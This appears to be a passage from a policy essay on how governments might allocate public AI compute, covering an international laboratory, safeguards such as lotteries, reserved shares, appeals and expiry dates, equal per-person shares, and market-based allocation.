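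A laboratory with members from every region would have a better claim than a private company to make decisions that affect all of humanity. One site might also be easier to protect than many competing ones, and members could agree to stop if a project looked unsafe. Rival countries could build trust by raising their contributions in small steps, in response to each other's increases. Spending on the shared project would also leave each country with less to spend on a secret one of the same size.

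Creating an international laboratory that dominated AI would be one of the largest expansions of international power in history, and an oppressive government might take control of it. Nobody has agreed on how to govern it. If votes depend on contributions, rich countries will control it, and if every country has one vote, the largest contributors may refuse to join. Separate laboratories might also try more approaches to safety than a single one would.

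The version that studies safety is the easiest to defend because it wouldn't need a monopoly and could publish most of its findings without giving any country a large lead. It would still need a fair way to choose projects and a steady budget for replacing chips, which wear out or become obsolete much sooner than a particle accelerator.

### Safeguards

Publishing the selection criteria is the easiest and most widely used safeguard. It gives everyone a standard for judging decisions, but it does little if the criteria are unfair. Publishing success rates by type of institution would help outsiders spot unfair criteria.

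Conflict-of-interest rules address favouritism and regulatory capture. Davies and Vipra propose independent advisory bodies whose members come from universities, civil society and smaller companies as well as large ones. They also suggest a waiting period before officials can take jobs with companies they dealt with. But strict rules can exclude the few people who understand the technology, so in small fields it may be better to let them advise but not vote. Governments need such rules for themselves too. If one government unit holds a stake in a start-up, a different one should decide whether the start-up gets more compute.

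Partial lotteries, which UKRI used in its 2026 call, work well when reviewers disagree. With 200 proposals for 40 awards, reviewers could fund the four best, reject the weakest 100 and draw the other 36 winners from the remaining 96. Each of those 96 teams would have a 37.5% chance, regardless of its connections. The allocator should check for misuse before the draw and limit the number of entries from each institution, since a large university could otherwise submit dozens. Where reviewers reliably identify the best projects, a lottery would lose useful information.

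Reserved shares help applicants who would lose an open competition, such as first-time users and small colleges. EuroHPC already keeps half of its capacity for researchers based in the EU and lets member states decide how to allocate the rest. A programme could similarly reserve a share for independent researchers who study AI companies' products. Reserved hours can go unused if too few eligible teams apply, so the allocator should open any unused hours to all applicants after a few months. It should also check that a small college named on an application will do the work itself and isn't a front for a larger partner.

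Appeals are most useful when an allocator refuses someone as a security risk. In the earlier screening example, nearly everyone the check flagged was harmless, and many could show this if they knew why they had been flagged. Some evidence may have to stay secret, but an independent reviewer with security clearance could examine it. Appeals against scientific judgements are less useful because reviewers so often disagree about good proposals that a second panel would only give applicants with time to complain another chance at a favourable result. These applicants should therefore have to show a factual error, a conflict of interest or a broken rule, and the programme should reserve a few compute hours for those who succeed.

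Governments can attach conditions to public compute so that the public shares in the value companies create with it. Davies and Vipra suggest that users could be required to publish their findings and share their models, while remaining free to sell products based on them. Nagar and Eaves (2025) report in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* that companies using EuroHPC must commit to publishing their results. Publication is a poor condition for a model that others could misuse, so the government could instead ask for shares in the company, part of the profits, or free supervised access for public researchers. Davies and Vipra found in 2024 that few programmes asked for profits or shares, partly because the programmes mostly supported basic research.

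Nagar and Eaves also ask whether public compute should go only to people who create public goods. That would limit value capture, and it fits the United States, where start-ups can raise private money fairly easily. Elsewhere, a promising company may have no other source of compute. The type of organisation is also an imperfect guide to who creates public goods, since a start-up may write free software and a university may patent its discoveries.

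Expiry dates stop temporary powers from becoming permanent. Sastry and colleagues want regulators to review compute controls at least once a year. They mention the US programme that controls dangerous germs and toxins, which by law must review its list at least every two years. A review is not enough for a power as strong as a compute reserve, which should end automatically by law unless legislators vote to renew it. The people who benefit will lobby for renewal, but they will have to do so in public. Ordinary research programmes need longer terms, because universities can't plan around a supercomputer that might close next year.

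### A share for everyone

A government could avoid choosing recipients by giving everyone an equal share of compute. Davies and Vipra cite the Public AI Network, a group that believes some AI capabilities are so important to public life that everyone should have affordable access to them.

An equal share of today's public machines would be tiny. Isambard-AI could produce at most 47.7 million GPU-hours a year, or about 41 minutes for each of the UK's roughly 69 million people. A person could use that time to get many answers from an already trained model, but could train almost nothing. About 145,000 people would have to pool their yearly shares to run a project of 100,000 GPU-hours.

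If people could sell their shares of compute, companies would buy most of them, and the scheme would work like a small cash payment. If they couldn't, many compute hours would go unused. A better version would give everyone a basic allowance on a public AI service and have large research projects compete for the rest. The allowance would treat people equally, but it wouldn't direct compute to those unlikely to misuse it, so the service's operator would have to monitor for abuse.

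### Leaving allocation to the market

Some critics would leave compute allocation to the market. They argue that buyers know their own needs better than officials do, and that a company that wastes its chips loses its own money. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central government regulator for AI because AI companies might bend it to their own interests, as might professions that AI threatens, including lawyers, doctors and teachers. The same groups could pressure an agency that allocated compute. For example, a medical association might oppose compute for a diagnostic tool that competed with its members.

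This is a good argument against a compute reserve, which would put most new chips under political control. It is much weaker against modest subsidies, because a researcher whom NAIRR refuses can still rent chips if they find other funding. Markets also neglect public goods, as Nagar and Eaves point out. Wealthy buyers can outbid careful ones, and a few firms dominate both chip design and cloud computing.

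Davies and Vipra want governments to make these markets more competitive as well as provide public compute. Regulators could require cloud services to work together, so that customers could switch easily, and make dominant firms offer fair access to essential software such as CUDA. These measures would lower costs for many users without officials having to choose which users benefit.
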